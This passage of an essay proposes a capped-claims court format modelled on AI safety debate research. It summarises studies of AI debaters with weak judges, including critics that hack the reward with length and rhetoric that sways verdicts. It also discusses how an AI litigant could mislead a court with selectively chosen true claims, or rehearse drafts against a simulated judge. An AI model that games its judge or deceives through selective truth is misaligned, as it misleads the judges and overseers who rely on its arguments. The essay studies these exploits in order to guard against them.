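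Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic's opinion helped in three pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that one good objection may help a judge more than a long exchange of briefs.

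In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with each turn limited to about 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still only a little better than chance. The researchers made the task hard on purpose by ensuring that about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief. Advice from a single adviser, who was as likely to argue for the wrong answer as for the right one, did not improve accuracy. Among weaker AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall from about 85 to 79 percent.

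Rhetoric can also sway the judge of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate. In some debates, one side argued at greater length, used jargon or logical fallacies, or framed the facts early, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. They also could not establish an effect for any single trick, so a length limit might remove only a small part of the problem.

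The best evidence for length limits comes from AI training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. Without a word limit, the criticisms grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. With the limits in place, debate kept the judge reliable for much longer than training without a critic. But the limits also kept the critic from explaining some points clearly, even when more detail could have helped the judge.

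### Assumptions that fail in court

The theory and most of the experiments assume that both debaters have access to the same facts. In a lawsuit, the seller may be the only one who knows what its server sent. The start-up cannot tell which of the seller's claims to contest until it has seen the logs, so a strict format has to come after discovery and cannot replace it.

The models also assume there is a right answer that the judge can recognise once the dispute is narrow enough. This is often true of questions of fact, but less true of questions about how a legal standard applies, such as which state has the "most significant relationship" to an accident. Experienced judges will still disagree about that question even after the parties have narrowed it to a single sentence.

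In the AI experiments, the two debaters are usually copies of the same model, whereas a tenant may face a company whose model is much better than the tenant's. The debaters also have opposing goals. Parties to a lawsuit mostly do too, but both sides may prefer to hide something from the judge, such as a defect that would interest the company's other customers.

AI debate is also mainly a training method, so it can tolerate some wrong verdicts if it rewards honesty on average. A court procedure that creates good incentives over 10,000 disputes may still be unfair to a litigant who has only one case and whose true claim it rejects.

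### A format that courts could test

With these problems in mind, we can design a format based on the list of three records. Courts could try it in ordinary disputes over money, once discovery has ended:

1. Each side files at most 12 numbered claims of up to 60 words. Each claim states one point and cites the exact passage that supports it, such as a line in a log or a paragraph of a precedent. A further 150 words explain why the claims add up to a win.
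2. The opponent chooses which claims to contest, in up to 100 words each and with a source of its own. It may lose at most four contests, but contests that it wins do not count toward this limit. It may use one contest to argue that the claims, even if true, do not support the conclusion.
3. The side that made a contested claim gets 100 words to reply. The judge rules on each contest and also checks two uncontested claims from each side at random.
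4. The judge accepts the other uncontested claims for this case only, decides who wins, and gives written reasons.

If each side brings four contests, the judge reads about 3,300 words from both sides combined, plus the cited passages. That word count is about a quarter of the limit for a single federal appeal brief.

In the data dispute, the seller might claim that the data reached the start-up's folder on 14 March, and cite the log line "transfer complete". The start-up could contest this by citing the cloud host's record, which shows that the folder received an empty file. The judge would compare the two short records and reject the claim. The seller cannot hide the log line among 300 other claims. The start-up can still contest every false claim it finds, because only failed contests count against it.

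The random checks help a weak opponent most. Suppose two of the seller's 12 claims are false, and the start-up has a 20 percent chance of recognising each false claim and contests only those it recognises. The chance of exposing at least one is 36 percent without random checks and 56 percent with them. If the start-up had a 70 percent chance of recognising each false claim, random checks would raise the chance of exposing at least one only from 91 to 94 percent.

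No court or researcher is known to have tested this format. A fair test would give judges invented cases with known answers, half argued in ordinary briefs and half in the restricted format. In some cases the opposing parties would have unequal AI systems, and some AI advocates would be told to exploit the rules. The numbers 12 and four are guesses and should be revised based on the results.

### Selective truth and other remaining exploits

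The most serious remaining problem is that a party can mislead the court with true claims. If 200 facts bear on a case, an AI system can search for the 12 that mislead most, and the cap makes that choice matter more. In the data dispute, the seller could limit itself to the true claim that its log contains the line "transfer complete". The start-up would then have to use its contest against the conclusion and explain that the software writes the same line for an empty file. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this trick similarly, by letting the honest debater challenge what the other side's true claims imply. This helps the start-up only if it knows how the software works. The judge could also follow Milgrom and Roberts and ask why the seller, which must have a record of the file's size, did not cite it.

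A litigant's choice of true claims can do harm even when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win honestly and still choose its statements to convey information that the judge did not need. In their model, small disclosures in each round can add up over a long debate. A company that expects to lose to a former employee might pick claims that are accurate and relevant but also make the employee look unstable to future employers. Short lists of claims limit this harm but do not prevent it.

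Parties will also try to combine several claims into one. The judge can strike out a claim that makes more than one point, though disputes over what counts as one point would take time. A party might instead cite a single source that nobody can check, such as an expert's model with 100 assumptions. The format could require the expert to identify the few assumptions that affect the result most, and require the judge to treat the claim as unproved if neither the opponent nor the judge can test it within a reasonable time. Like prover-estimator debate, this rule would sometimes reject a sound analysis. According to EWI, English courts already limit expert reports in some mid-sized cases to 20 pages, not counting photographs, plans and technical articles. That exclusion is sensible, but an AI system could use it to get around the limit by moving material into the excluded documents.

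Word limits don't prevent jargon or clever framing. An AI litigant could also test an 870-word draft on a simulated judge more easily than a 13,000-word one.

### What an unusual case would lose

When judges cut the length limit for federal appeal briefs in 2016, many lawyers objected. Butler Snow's *Pithy Briefs to Become Procedural Mandate* (2016) quotes Nancy Winkelman, then president of the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers: "There are cases where the facts are complicated". Winkelman was right, even though lawyers have an interest in being allowed to write more. A limit of 12 claims is far stricter than the one that worried her.

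These limits would do the most harm to cases that depend on a pattern. A worker may have put up with 60 small humiliations, each too minor to matter alone. If she lists only 12, the employer can explain each one away. She could instead claim once that there were 60 incidents and cite a table of them, but the judge would need to consider the table as a whole. The English family rules have a similar weakness. According to Mackrell, they exclude photographs and social media messages from the hearing file unless the court permits them, although someone leaving a controlling partner may have little other evidence.

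Such limits would also hinder new legal arguments, because a lawyer cannot cite a precedent for something no court has decided. In 1908 Louis Brandeis defended an Oregon law that limited women's working hours with a brief of more than 100 pages, nearly all of it about health and working conditions. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Some of the science looks poor today, but this way of arguing changed American litigation, and a standard form of the time would have left no room for it.

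Courts therefore need exceptions, and AI makes exceptions harder to manage because it can write a plausible request for one in every case. Each request should be no longer than a page and identify what the format would exclude. If the judge grants 24 claims instead of 12, the opponent should get more time and be allowed twice as many failed contests. A party would then have less reason to ask for extra space just to exhaust the other side. Judges should also grant exceptions more readily to people without lawyers, who may not know which of their facts is unusual.

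### The right to be heard

The main objection to any such format is that people have a right to be heard before a court takes something from them. That right has never included unlimited pages, and courts have enforced length limits for decades. But a cap on claims is more restrictive than a cap on words, because it can force a party to abandon a point.

When someone argues that a procedure denies due process, American courts weigh three things under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and whether a further safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. By this test, the format looks defensible in a $90,000 dispute between two companies, if experiments show that it does not make judges less accurate. It looks much harder to defend when a parent may lose a child or a tenant may lose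 a home.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to let welfare recipients speak in person before it ended their benefits. One reason was that most recipients could not write effectively or pay someone to help them, which AI has made less of a problem. The other was that a speaker can adapt an argument to whatever the decision-maker seems to find important, which a litigant cannot do with a list of 12 claims fixed in advance.

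The European Court of Human Rights allows national courts to leave some arguments unanswered. In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), it held that a fair trial does not require a detailed answer to every argument. But in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), it found a violation because a Spanish court had ignored a tenant's potentially decisive argument that the landlord had sued too late. A European court could therefore probably limit how many arguments it answers, as long as it still answers any that might change the result.

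The format should therefore let the parties speak outside the form. Each party could have ten minutes to tell the judge in their own words what the case is about and what the list left out, and the judge could then add a claim to it. Ten minutes is too short for an AI system to present 300 arguments. This takes 20 minutes per case, which a judge with 100 cases in a morning does not have, so the most crowded courts could not adopt the format fairly without more judges. The judge should also record any request for extra claims and the reason for refusing it, so that an appeals court can order a new hearing if the excluded point might have mattered.
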